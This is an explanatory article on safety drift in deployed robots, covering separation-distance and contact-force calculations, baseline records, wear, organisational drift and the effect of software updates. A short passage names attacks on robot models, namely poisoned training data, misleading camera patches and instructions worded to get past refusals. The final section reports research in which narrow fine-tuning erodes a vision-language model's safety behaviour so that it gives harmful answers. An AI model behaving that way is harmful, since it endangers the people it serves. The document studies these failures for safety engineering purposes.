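# Safety drift in deployed robots and reducing their capabilities in response

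## What a robot's safety margin is and how to calculate it

Safety drift is a decline in a robot's safety margin after its release. Before a robot goes into service, its manufacturer, the company that installs it, or the employer who will run it judges it safe enough to use, based on measurements taken at a particular time, such as how quickly the arm stopped, how long the software took to react, and how close people came. Those values change as brakes wear, engineers replace the software, shelving goes up on what was open floor, and workers come closer than they did in the first month. When the margin shrinks, the people responsible can repair the robot or return to earlier software. They can also impose a capability reduction, which is a limit on the robot's speed, force, location, tasks or independence made because its safety is in doubt.

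The problem arises for robot arms in factories, mobile robots in warehouses and hospitals, humanoids and driverless cars. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call the newer machines "embodied AI", meaning AI systems that learn through perception and action in the physical world. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. This matters here because most robot safety calculations come from traditional robotics.

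### How a deployed robot works

A deployed robot runs a loop in which sensors, such as cameras, laser scanners and joint encoders, measure its surroundings and its own position. A policy, the program that turns sensor readings into actions, selects the next movement, and a controller converts that movement into motor commands. Protective functions can slow or stop the robot whatever the policy has selected.

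In older industrial robots, an engineer wrote the policy by hand as a fixed sequence. In newer ones, it is usually a trained neural network, often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a large language model that combines the image with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the action. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the policy makes around 5 to 10 decisions a second, while the controller beneath it makes 100 to 1,000. Because the policy is slower, it commonly sends the controller a short sequence of movements and computes the next sequence while the controller carries out the first.

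The protective functions range from an emergency-stop button to a safety filter, which alters or blocks a policy's commands when they would break a safety constraint. Some robots also have a fallback controller, a simpler and better verified program that takes over when the main policy may be unreliable. Li and colleagues argue that a VLA model cannot be deployed in a factory without certified mechanisms beneath it. The model's output can vary between runs and with small changes in the image or wording, while factory standards require force limits, monitored speeds and safety-rated stops.

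Approval therefore covers a combination of parts. Yang and colleagues treat the trained model, the code around it, the robot and sensor firmware, the calibration, the safety controller and the operating domain as one unit. The operating domain, which the car industry calls the operational design domain, is the set of places, weather conditions, speeds and tasks for which somebody judged the robot safe. They consider a change to any safety-relevant item to create a new unit, which somebody has to assess again.

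### Margin, baseline and drift

A safety margin is the distance, in a stated unit, between how a robot operates and the point at which it could cause harm. For a robot arm beside a worker, the unit may be metres of clearance or newtons of contact force. For a fleet of driverless cars, it is more often events per hour. The baseline is the margin and event rates recorded when the robot was accepted for use, and later values mean little without it. Safety drift is a decline in the margin after release, gradual or in steps, that is not evident from any single failure.

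That last condition separates drift from a sudden fault. When a cable breaks or an encoder stops reporting, the robot's diagnostics normally register the failure, the machine stops, and a technician can find the cause. A brake that takes slightly longer to stop the robot each month passes its diagnostics until it is out of tolerance. The difference is one of degree, so a maintenance engineer might fairly call the last stage of this wear a fault.

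An attack differs from drift because a person intends the harm. Perlo and colleagues distinguish malicious from accidental harm, and Li and colleagues organise much of their survey around attacks such as poisoned training data, printed patches that mislead a camera, and instructions worded to get past a model's refusals. An attack may reduce the safety margin by the same amount as an accident but need a different response. If a camera misses people because its lens is scratched, the robot needs scheduled inspections. If it misses them because of a sticker, workers are just as exposed, but someone also has to find out who put it there. Poisoned data that arrives with a routine update will at first look exactly like drift, so an investigator should not decide early which of the two is the cause.

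The literature on robot models uses "safety drift" more narrowly. Li and colleagues apply it to updates after deployment, when developers fine-tune a VLA model or retrain it on users' feedback and previously safe behaviour degrades, perhaps unnoticed until something goes wrong. That usage excludes physical changes such as worn brakes, which engineers call degradation, wear or calibration drift. Yang and colleagues write of a shrinking distance to a release criterion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) instead describes safety that is maintained, defining trustworthiness as "sustained safe success" and reserving the top of its six grades for systems that stay trustworthy under governed change. A single term for all these causes is convenient because a loss of clearance affects the person next to the robot in the same way whatever caused it.

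### The protective separation distance

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) compares the two main ways to protect people who share a space with a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the person far enough away for the robot to stop before contact. Power and force limiting permits contact but limits its force. Both methods limit the robot's speed and yield a safety margin in physical units.

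The first method, speed and separation monitoring, relies on the protective separation distance, which is the shortest distance the standard permits between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives guidance on it. The second edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), a full standard, now covers the method in clause 5.14.5 and the distance in Annex L. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions and describes this move in detail. Annex L is normative, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard must follow it, whereas the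 limits on contact are in Annex M, which is only informative. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the operators are working adults. It does not cover a delivery robot on a pavement, although the same physics applies.

The required distance is everything that person and robot cover before the robot is at rest, plus allowances for what the sensors cannot resolve:

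S = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + D + A

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the reaction time, from the person's arrival at the boundary to the start of braking. Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and D is the distance it covers while stopping. The person keeps walking through both periods, so the first term uses Tᵣ + Tₛ. A combines three quantities that the standard lists separately: how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before detection, the error in the person's measured position, and the error in the robot's.

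The result depends on the value chosen for each input. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 m/s as the person's speed when no sensor measures it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that ISO 13855, the related standard on where to place safeguards, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body but 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* also applies the formula to a UR10e, a commercial arm, at 5 m/s and gets 0.236 m before sensor allowances. That distance looks too short, because the calculation combines a stopping time of 100 ms with a stopping distance of 50 mm, yet an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms covers 250 mm. Speed, stopping time and stopping distance need to come from the same test, with the load the robot will carry in use.

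A learned model can affect the formula through reaction time. Yang and colleagues divide reaction time into sensing, perception, inference, communication and actuation, so a slower neural network lengthens the required distance if it is part of the process that detects a person and stops the robot. In the cells of *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field, where the robot slows as a person approaches, and an inner protective field, where it stops. If the scanner triggers that stop directly, a slow policy does not delay it. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, however, deep learning locates the people in the workspace and the permitted speed depends on the result, so the network's full delay adds to the reaction time.

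### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A robot arm moves at 1.0 m/s in a cell where a camera system with a learned person detector triggers the stop, and the arm keeps its full speed until then. A person walks at 1.6 m/s. The system takes 0.10 s to react, and the arm takes 0.30 s to stop, covering 0.15 m as it does. The allowances total 0.20 m, and the installer has configured a separation of 1.20 m. The second column of figures shows the same cell after a software update that adds 0.10 s of delay, and the third shows it with the original software and brakes that are 20% weaker.

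| Distance in metres | Baseline | 0.10 s extra delay | Brakes 20% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Allowances | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Required separation | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Margin at 1.20 m configured | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

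The baseline margin is 0.11 m, roughly the width of a hand. Delay reduces it quickly because the person and the robot both keep moving. At a combined 2.6 m/s, they close 0.26 m in a tenth of a second, the same figure that Yang and colleagues reach at these speeds, so a delay of about 42 milliseconds uses up the whole margin. Weaker brakes increase the stopping time from 0.30 to 0.375 s. Most of the resulting loss comes from the person, who walks another 0.12 m, while the arm travels only about 0.04 m further. The choice of walking speed matters as much. If the installer had used 2.0 m/s, the figure for a reaching hand, the required distance would have been 1.25 m and the cell would have failed on its first day.

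Small changes can also combine to make the margin negative. Thirty milliseconds of extra delay would leave a margin of about 0.03 m, and brakes 6% weaker would leave 0.07 m, but both together would bring it to about -0.01 m. A software team and a maintenance team could each approve their own change in good faith, because either change alone leaves a positive margin.

No collision has occurred in any of these cases, and there may be none for years. Yang and colleagues screen a hazard by multiplying the share of time a person is exposed, the chance of a hazardous event during that exposure, and the chance that the person fails to get out of the way. Even with a negative margin, this product stays low if the worker seldom walks straight at the arm and steps back when it swings round. But the owner can no longer be sure that the robot will stop before someone walking at the assumed speed can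 reach it, and won't learn this from accident records, at least not early.

A check can also miss a negative safety margin by using an outdated separation requirement. Yang and colleagues describe a robot cell whose required separation at release is 1.90 m. Later, its reaction time is 60 ms longer, its braking is 40% weaker and its sensing is less certain by 0.10 m. These changes raise the requirement to about 2.86 m, with the weaker braking alone adding 0.70 m. A person standing 2.0 m away would meet the old requirement but be 0.86 m too close under the current one. The person who checks the margin therefore has to recalculate the requirement as well as measure the distance, and should use the longest credible reaction time and the weakest credible braking instead of averages. Even then, a series of positive spot checks does not prove that the margin never fell below zero between them.

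The calculation is less certain for a humanoid. An arm bolted to the floor can brake, but a walking robot has to stay upright as it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that its stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride when the stop is triggered. The robot can also walk towards the boundary, which adds its speed to the person's. The study therefore gives the separation distance as an upper bound based on worst-case measurements, and does not claim certification. A new balancing policy could change the stopping time even if the motors and sensors stayed the same.

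### Recording a baseline

A margin of 0.11 m is of little use a year later unless somebody wrote down where it came from. The record should list each assumption behind the safety judgement, its value at acceptance, the limit beyond which the judgement no longer holds, and who checks it. For the illustrative cell it might look like this:

| Assumption | Baseline | Limit | Who checks it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
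| Person's approach speed | 1.6 m/s, assumed | 1.6 m/s | Safety engineer, by watching the cell after any change of task or layout |
| Robot's speed | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | Safety controller, continuously |
| Longest reaction time | 0.10 s | 0.12 s | Software team, on the real robot before each update |
| Stopping time and distance at full load | 0.30 s and 0.15 m | 0.31 s and 0.155 m | Maintenance technician, monthly stop test |
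| Reach and position allowances | 0.20 m | 0.22 m | Maintenance technician, at each sensor calibration |
| Configured separation | 1.20 m | No less than 1.20 m | Safety engineer, by comparing the stored settings |

The limits divide a single margin among the values in the table. If only reaction time changed, it could rise to 0.14 s before the cell's margin went negative, but a limit of 0.14 s would leave no margin for changes in the brakes. With every row at its limit, the requirement is 1.18 m and the cell still has just under 0.02 m of margin. If each limit were set as if the other values stayed fixed, the record would permit the combination of small changes described above.

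Some of this information is now required. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires the instruction handbook to specify every safety function with its response time, and requires checksums on safety settings so that a later reader can tell whether anybody has altered them. Yang and colleagues would add a review interval to each entry and, where someone else controls the condition, an arrangement for notice of planned changes. For example, a robot may depend on a building's lifts or wireless network, and the people who run them may never have heard of its safety assessment. The record sets out each party's obligations and how a breach would be discovered, but, as Yang and colleagues point out, it cannot make the condition hold.

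The record supplies the facts for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a robot is safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For the cell above, the claim is that the arm is at rest before a walking person can reach it, and the separation formula and the measured values in the table support that claim. If nobody updates the safety case, it describes the robot only as it was in the week of the tests. Yang and colleagues therefore want a monitored safety case, in which each piece of evidence has an owner, an acceptance threshold and an event that makes it expire, such as a change to the model, sensor, firmware, calibration or gripper. In their view, a claim can remain valid after deployment, but someone has to keep its evidence current.

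### Margins that can only be estimated

Contact force, like distance, follows from physics. In the simplified model that Yang and colleagues use, the peak force of a brief contact is

F = v × √(k × m)

where v is the closing speed, k the stiffness of the contact and m the combined effective mass, found from 1/m = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂ for the body part and the robot. Take, again for illustration, a body part of 4 kg, a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg, a stiffness of 30,000 N/m and a speed of 0.5 m/s. The combined mass is 3 kg and the force 150 N. Against a limit of 180 N the margin is 30 N. If worn padding doubled the stiffness of the contact, the force would rise to about 212 N and the margin would fall to minus 32 N, with speed, software and brakes all unchanged. The model is an idealisation that does not replace testing, and the 2025 standard, as Hartmann and colleagues record, newly requires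 installers to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

Neither formula measures whether the robot is doing the right thing. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that places a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The robot can keep its distance from everyone and never exceed a force limit, and the glass will still fall and break. Distance and force can be calculated from a few measurable inputs, but no known equation uses a neural network's weights to calculate the chance that it will misjudge a table. Li and colleagues point out that there are also far too many possible combinations of instructions, camera views, human behaviour and surroundings to test one by one.

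The last step is to run the robot many times in situations that matter and count its unsafe actions. Yang and colleagues give an example with a limit of 1% unsafe actions. Tests at release produced 4 unsafe actions in 1,500 episodes, so the true rate is below 0.61% with 95% confidence. The margin is the difference between the limit and this upper bound, or 0.39 percentage points. In a later period, 10 unsafe actions in 2,000 episodes raise the bound to 0.85% and reduce the margin to 0.15 points. The robot still meets its criterion, but judging whether its behaviour has changed requires a statistical test, because counts this small vary by chance. Human intervention adds further uncertainty, because when an operator takes over, nobody learns how the episode would have ended.

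A margin estimated by counting unsafe actions also depends on the mix of situations in which they were counted. A low rate of unsafe actions in empty corridors by day does not show that the rate will be low in a crowded corridor with a wet floor at night. If the robot starts working in such a corridor, the estimate no longer applies, even if the policy is unchanged. The separation formula also depends on measured conditions, but an engineer can measure a new braking distance in an afternoon, while re-estimating the policy's rate of unsafe actions may take thousands more episodes.

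Both kinds of margin can shrink at the same time. In the same example from Yang and colleagues, the robot's reaction loop slowed from 60 to 88 ms against a deadline of 100 ms, which cut its margin from 40 to 12 ms while the margin on unsafe actions also fell. They advise against using the smallest margin as a combined score, because milliseconds and percentage points cannot be compared. The baseline record therefore needs a separate row for each margin, with its own unit and limit.

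## How wear, surroundings and people's habits reduce the margin

Wear, changed surroundings and people's habits can all reduce a robot's safety margin, even if its software has not changed since its owner approved it. The evidence is uneven. Engineers can measure wear directly on individual machines, and simulations now cover changed surroundings in some detail, but the main theories about people's habits come from work on ships, spacecraft and military aircraft.

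### Wear, dirt and heat

When a brake weakens, stopping time increases by a larger percentage than the braking lost. Stopping time is speed divided by deceleration, so brakes 10% weaker take 11% longer and brakes 40% weaker take 67% longer. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates its stopping time from a deceleration limit of 1.5 rad/s². At that rate, for example, a joint turning at 1.5 rad/s stops in one second and sweeps 0.75 rad, so the end of a 0.8 m arm travels 0.60 m. With 10% less braking, it travels 0.67 m. Brake wear usually builds up over months and shows up as a longer stop in a timed test at full load.

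Worn gears leave play between the motor and the joint. The encoder often sits on the motor side of the gears, so the robot's tool may not be quite where the controller calculates it to be. This increases the robot's position error, one of the allowances in the separation formula. A technician can check for play by moving the tool to the same point from the left and from the right and seeing whether it stops in the same place.

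A force sensor drifts when its zero point moves. If it reads 20 N low, a robot set to stop at 165 N stops at 185 N, past the 180 N limit in the earlier contact example. A temperature change can shift the zero point within a working day, and a hard knock can shift it immediately. Drift shows up as a nonzero reading when nothing is touching the robot.

Small changes in a camera's angle matter because the resulting position error grows with distance. A camera tilted by one degree misplaces a person 3 m away by about 5 cm, nearly half the 0.11 m margin of the illustrative cell. In *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) attribute lost calibration to vibration, thermal expansion and mechanical drift. They add that software which corrects the calibration while the robot runs takes up computing time, so the robot may become more accurate but react more slowly.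 An owner can detect the tilt when a fixed marker appears to have moved in the image.

Dirt mostly delays detection. Dust or grease on a lens, or on the cover of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), weakens the signal, and the system may not register a person until they are closer. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.32 m if the system detects them 0.2 s late. The dirt can take an hour or a season to build up, depending on the site. Weaker lidar returns from a fixed wall are a fairly reliable sign of dirt on the cover.

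Heat slows the computer that runs the policy, because its power management lowers the clock speed to prevent overheating. Grover and colleagues cite a finding that mixed workloads cut steady throughput by as much as 60% compared with a cold start, and benchmark studies in which heavy workloads began to slow within minutes. A 60% cut means that each calculation takes two and a half times as long. If the illustrative cell's whole reaction time rose in proportion, from 0.10 to 0.25 s, the person and the robot would move another 0.39 m closer together, more than three times the margin. That is the worst case, and the slowdown ends when the computer cools. But a technician who always runs the timing test before the computer heats up could record a pass each time on a robot that later becomes too slow.

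Traditional robot software corrects for some of these changes as it runs by continually estimating the robot's state and the errors in its sensors, but a trained policy usually stays fixed after release. Grover and colleagues point out that the policy's predictions can remain consistent with one another while departing from the robot's true physical state. Recovery is then difficult because the drift that caused the policy's errors also degrades the readings that might have corrected them. The error builds up over long runs, and short tests tend to miss it.

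### Changed surroundings

A new shelf can reduce the margin in an afternoon, even when every component is working properly. Suppose the shelf stands beside the illustrative cell and hides anyone approaching until they are 0.90 m from the arm. The required separation is still 1.09 m, so the margin on that side falls from 0.11 m to minus 0.19 m. Signs of this would include protective stops that begin when people are closer than before and a floor plan that no longer matches the room.

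Geometry can account for the shelf, but it cannot predict what a learned policy will do when objects, lighting or camera views differ from its training data. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests this in simulation by extending LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks on which many policies now score close to the maximum. Its developers had noticed that when they removed the target object, the arm still made the same grasp under high-scoring policies. When they moved the object, the arm still went to where the object had usually been in training, and when they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, the arm followed nearly the same path. They caution that this does not prove the policies had memorised their training.

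The benchmark has 22 static shifts, in place before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin partway through a task. The developers tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Twelve were VLA models, including OpenVLA, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Three were world-action models, which use a learned prediction of how the scene will change, and two had extra training for robustness. In normal conditions, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Static shifts lowered their average success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, with an average of about 32. Runtime shifts lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points, with an average of 26.5.

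A policy's score in normal conditions was a poor guide to its performance in other conditions. FastWAM, a world-action model, scored higher than π0.5 in normal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but lower under runtime shifts (70.1% against 73.8%). The differences are much larger for single faults. The table gives success rates for five of the policies, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

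| Success rate, % | Normal | Camera offset | Robot calibration offset | Degraded image | Changed timing | Restricted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 64 | 59 | 4 | 61 | 5 | 8 |
| π0.5 | 93 | 0 | 91 | 92 | 1 | 18 |
| X-VLA | 95 | 20 | 36 | 98 | 72 | 26 |
| FastWAM | 98 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| LingBot-VA | 99 | 6 | 98 | 81 | 87 | 89 |

Several of these shifts resemble hardware faults. The camera offset matches a mount that has moved, the calibration offset matches an error in the robot's joints or tool position, and the noisy, blurred image roughly matches a dirty lens. The moved camera hardly affected the older π0, but the calibration offset almost always made it fail. The reverse was true of its successor, π0.5. An owner who replaced π0 with π0.5 would also need to change the maintenance schedule, because the joint check that mattered most for π0 matters less for π0.5, which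 depends far more on its camera.

Changes in timing hurt performance the most. When the benchmark imposed a fixed delay or altered how often the robot acted or replanned, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of attempts or fewer. A brief spike in delay was much less harmful. The five policies that the developers examined more closely still succeeded in about 80% to 89% of attempts with one. When heat slows a robot's computer, the effect is more like the lasting delay than the spike, although the benchmark does not reproduce any particular amount of overheating.

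Changes that a supervisor would notice at once were often harmless. For the same five policies, changing the lighting or exposure during the task lowered success by at most three percentage points. Success fell to between 5% and 50% when the target object moved as the arm approached it, and to between 9% and 21% when an obstacle was placed in the arm's path. The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of attempts when the container it had to fill was in a new place from the start, but in only 29% when the container moved during the task. For camera changes, it succeeded in 6% of attempts when the change was present from the start and 61% when it happened during the task. Tests in a rearranged room where nothing moves therefore cannot replace tests in a room where people keep moving things.

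The policies might not do better if they made more use of what they see. The developers briefly froze the camera image just before the change, and both policies did better when they could not immediately see an obstacle in the path. π0.5 succeeded in 41% of attempts with the frozen image and 21% with live images. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, succeeded in 50% with the frozen image and 9% with live images.

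The benchmark's main limit as safety evidence is that it counts finished tasks, so those percentages do not show whether the arm hit the obstacle on its way. A robot could brush against a person's hand and still succeed, or stop halfway and fail without endangering anyone. The developers also left mass, friction and stiffness unchanged, so the results cannot show what a worn gear or a slippery floor would do. A fall of 30 points is good evidence that an earlier estimate of the rate of unsafe actions no longer applies, but it does not give the new rate.

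Retraining helped much more with some shifts than others. Fine-tuning π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks raised its success rate from 20% to 96% with path obstacles, but only from 8% to 21% with camera calibration shifts. Straightening a tilted camera will probably help more than training the policy to tolerate the tilt.

Deploying a robot at a new site brings many of these changes at once. The lighting, floor, objects and staff habits may all differ from those at the site where the baseline was recorded. The recorded margin describes the old site, even though the owner may see the same robot doing the same job. Outdoors, weather can take a vehicle outside its operating domain within an hour, and flooding led to one of the recalls by Waymo, the driverless-car company.

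### Pressure, habit and written procedure

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first makes the firm fail economically, crossing the second makes the workload unacceptable, and crossing the third makes the work itself unacceptable and can lead to an accident. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the first boundary, and workers look for the easiest way to do the job, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures move work towards the third. People try small variations in how they do the job, somewhat at random, but the two pressures give these variations a direction. Safety campaigns push work back from the third boundary. People respond to where they perceive that boundary to be, and the real one lies further out, which leaves room for error until the perceived boundary moves outward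 too.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different departments had decided on cargo loads, passenger numbers, berths, schedules and crew working patterns at different times, each trying to save money or time. No department could see how far the others had already reduced the ship's stability and its crew's room for error. Rasmussen concluded from court reports on this accident, and on those at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, that the organisations had been moving towards an accident for some time under pressure to cut costs, and that the accidents were not caused by independent errors that happened to coincide.

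Baron (2018), in *Procedural Drift*, writes that departure from procedure has been a primary or contributing cause of most aviation accidents. Rasmussen, however, observed that workers hardly ever follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by obeying every rule. An investigator will therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, but would also find one on most days without an accident. Baron's claim is not enough to judge how dangerous the departures were without a comparison with normal work.

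The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way that organisations lose their safety margin. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts her research on the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could damage the rubber seals. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure, although she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. Engineers had kept repairing the seals, the shuttle had kept returning, and NASA had come to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Times Higher Education's *Risk in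 the rules* quotes her as saying that engineers and managers had built up a view that "allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong".

In Vaughan's account, each review compared the damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped between 1977 and 1986 without anyone deciding to lower it. A robot's owner can make the same mistake when testing stopping time. If stopping time rises by 2% a month, each monthly result looks almost identical to the last, but after a year the robot takes 27% longer to stop. The technician therefore has to compare each result with the baseline measured at acceptance.

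Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied a 1994 incident in which American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. His publisher, Princeton University Press, summarises his idea of practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In Vaughan's case, NASA officials had signed for the risk they accepted, so it was recorded in the files. Under practical drift, the files may be in order even though people no longer follow the procedures, so anyone inspecting a robot site has to watch them work to find out.

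Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* attributes the same shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation, which makes the drift somebody's responsibility. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's wider work to AI, including her lesson that migration towards higher risk is predictable. Designers can prevent some of this migration, and operators can detect the rest through leading indicators if the organisation assigns someone to watch for them.

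### People who grow used to robots

Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook did not study robots, so any conclusion about robot sites drawn from their work is a prediction. The pressures they describe certainly exist at those sites, though. Suppose a worker's shortest route crosses the outer field, where a person's presence slows the robot arm. If each crossing delays production by three seconds, 200 crossings a shift add up to ten minutes. Shrinking the field would satisfy both the worker, who wants to keep the short route, and the supervisor, who wants the ten minutes back.

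Experience will tend to reassure workers who take the shortcut. If each crossing carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, a worker who made 50,000 crossings a year would have about a 61% chance of getting through the year unhurt. Most such workers would conclude from a year of personal experience that the shortcut was safe. Similarly, a pedestrian who has seen driverless cars give way many times might step out with less room to spare.

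If people grow used to a robot, the effect on the margin depends on how their behavior changes. Workers who walk faster beside the arm or lean further over it invalidate an assumption in the separation formula. Workers who stop reacting to a warning light lose a protection. The formula never included that protection, but an estimate of how often people get out of the way may have. Bypassing a guard can remove the protective stop altogether.

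These habits also leave different signs. People who come closer will trigger more protective stops, while covering or muting a scanner reduces the number of stops and makes the site look safer. A sudden, unexplained drop in stops is therefore a reason to inspect the site. In one respect, robot sites are easier to supervise than the shuttle was. NASA's engineers could examine the seals only after a flight, but a working scanner can record the distance of every approach in metres. An owner could use those records to measure the migration that Rasmussen showed only in a diagram.

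### When causes combine

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested pairs of shifts. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts when an opening had a different size and position, and in 87% to 99% when an object had a different colour. With both changes at once, they succeeded in only 9% to 13%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, π0.5 would have succeeded in about 65%. But all five policies ended up close to one success in eight, and the benchmark has eight tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them nearly impossible. In another pair, an object blocking the place where the robot had to put its load reduced success to between 15% and 21%, but success was 60% to 81% when the robot's own state was also disturbed. An extra disturbance should not help, so the paired tests probably differed from the single ones in some other way. The results show that passing each test separately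 does not guarantee passing both together, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

Losses are simpler to add up for a physical margin, as they were for the extra delay and weaker brakes in the illustrative cell. In that cell, the tilted camera reduces the margin by 0.05 m, and workers who now routinely hurry past at 1.8 m/s reduce it by another 0.08 m, leaving it at about minus 0.02 m.

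## How a software update can reduce the margin, and how to test it before release

A software update can reduce the safety margin of every robot in a fleet at once, whereas worn brakes and moved shelves affect one site at a time. Developers release updates to correct faults and add skills, but a single update may make a robot safer at one task and more dangerous at another. An update can change the robot's timing or the way the software turns the network's outputs into movements. Retraining can remove behaviour that the old version had, and the new policy may no longer work well with the functions meant to recover the robot when something goes wrong.

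### Changed timing

A slower network lengthens the reaction time in the separation formula, as in the earlier example of a 0.10 s delay, but an update can also reduce the margin without adding any delay. Many policies output small displacements, such as 2 cm forward, and the controller carries out a fixed number of them each second. At 10 per second, the arm moves at 0.2 m/s. If an update raises the rate to 20 per second and keeps the displacements the same, the arm moves at 0.4 m/s, and the peak force of a brief contact doubles.

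Lengthening the planned sequence of actions can also reduce the margin. A policy that plans eight actions at a time and carries out ten a second relies on the same image for 0.8 s. If an update lengthens the sequence to 16 actions to make the movement smoother, the policy relies on one image for 1.6 s, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.6 m. A scanner that stops the arm directly would still work, but any avoidance that depends on the policy would come late. Engineers can't assume the policy will adapt, since most of the policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* almost always failed after a lasting change in timing.

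### The same network, different movements

A VLA network usually outputs a number on a common scale rather than a speed in metres per second. The software converts that number using a normalisation record, which holds a low and a high value from the training data for each direction of movement. The software may contain several records, one for each training dataset, and a configuration setting selects which one to use. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) examined what happens when the setting selects the wrong record and the network's weights stay the same.

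If z is the network's output, the correct record converts it to L + z × (H − L), where L is the low value and H the high one. A wrong record with values L′ and H′ shifts the movement by

shift = (L′ − L) + z × [(H′ − L′) − (H − L)]

Suppose the correct record runs from −10 to 10 cm/s and the wrong one from −6 to 18 cm/s. With the wrong record, an output of 0.8 moves the arm at 13.2 cm/s instead of 6 cm/s, and an output of 0.5 moves it at 6 cm/s instead of holding it still. Comparing the network's weights or outputs before and after the update would show no difference.

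Tai put recorded demonstrations from the LIBERO tasks on the common scale with the correct record, converted them back with a wrong one, and replayed the movements in simulation from the same starting positions. The wrong record came from a related dataset, so an engineer might copy it by mistake. The number of successful demonstrations fell from 28 of 28 to 2 in one group of tasks and from 26 of 26 to none in another. With values a quarter of the way from the correct record to the wrong one, only 17 of the 28 and 9 of the 26 succeeded.

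These tests replayed fixed movements, with no network running and no camera feedback. A live policy receives new images and might correct some of the error or increase it. The failures were also unfinished tasks, not necessarily collisions. The result is weak evidence about accident rates, but it shows that a robot can pass a check of its weights alone and still move differently.

An engineer can easily check for this problem before the robot moves by decoding the same recorded outputs with the old and the new record and comparing the results. The size of the shift is only a rough guide to the danger. In the first group of tasks, a record with a smaller average shift left five successes, while one with a larger shift left eight. An unexplained shift of any size should therefore stop the release. Tai adds that passing this check meets only one of the conditions for deployment.

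### Behaviour lost in retraining

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, deliberately retrained Gemma3-4B, a small model that answers questions about images, so that it lost safe behaviour. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples whose answers applied racial stereotypes to photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated everyday images. A second model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely harmful), and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from about 1 to 71 after fine-tuning.

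With text-only questions, the score rose only to 41. In a version with fewer trainable parameters, the score was 39 with images but stayed at about 1 with text. A developer who tested that version by typing questions would have found nothing wrong. The developer of a VLA model could easily make the same mistake, since typed questions are quicker to prepare than camera scenes.

Gulati and Raval also report that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12, with an error of 1.51. They report the same score and error for the version with fewer trainable parameters, which they trained only on harmful data, so one of the results may be a copying error. Further training on harmless examples lowered the score but did not remove all the harmful behaviour. A developer who finds such a loss of safety would do better to restore the old weights than to try to correct it with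 more training.

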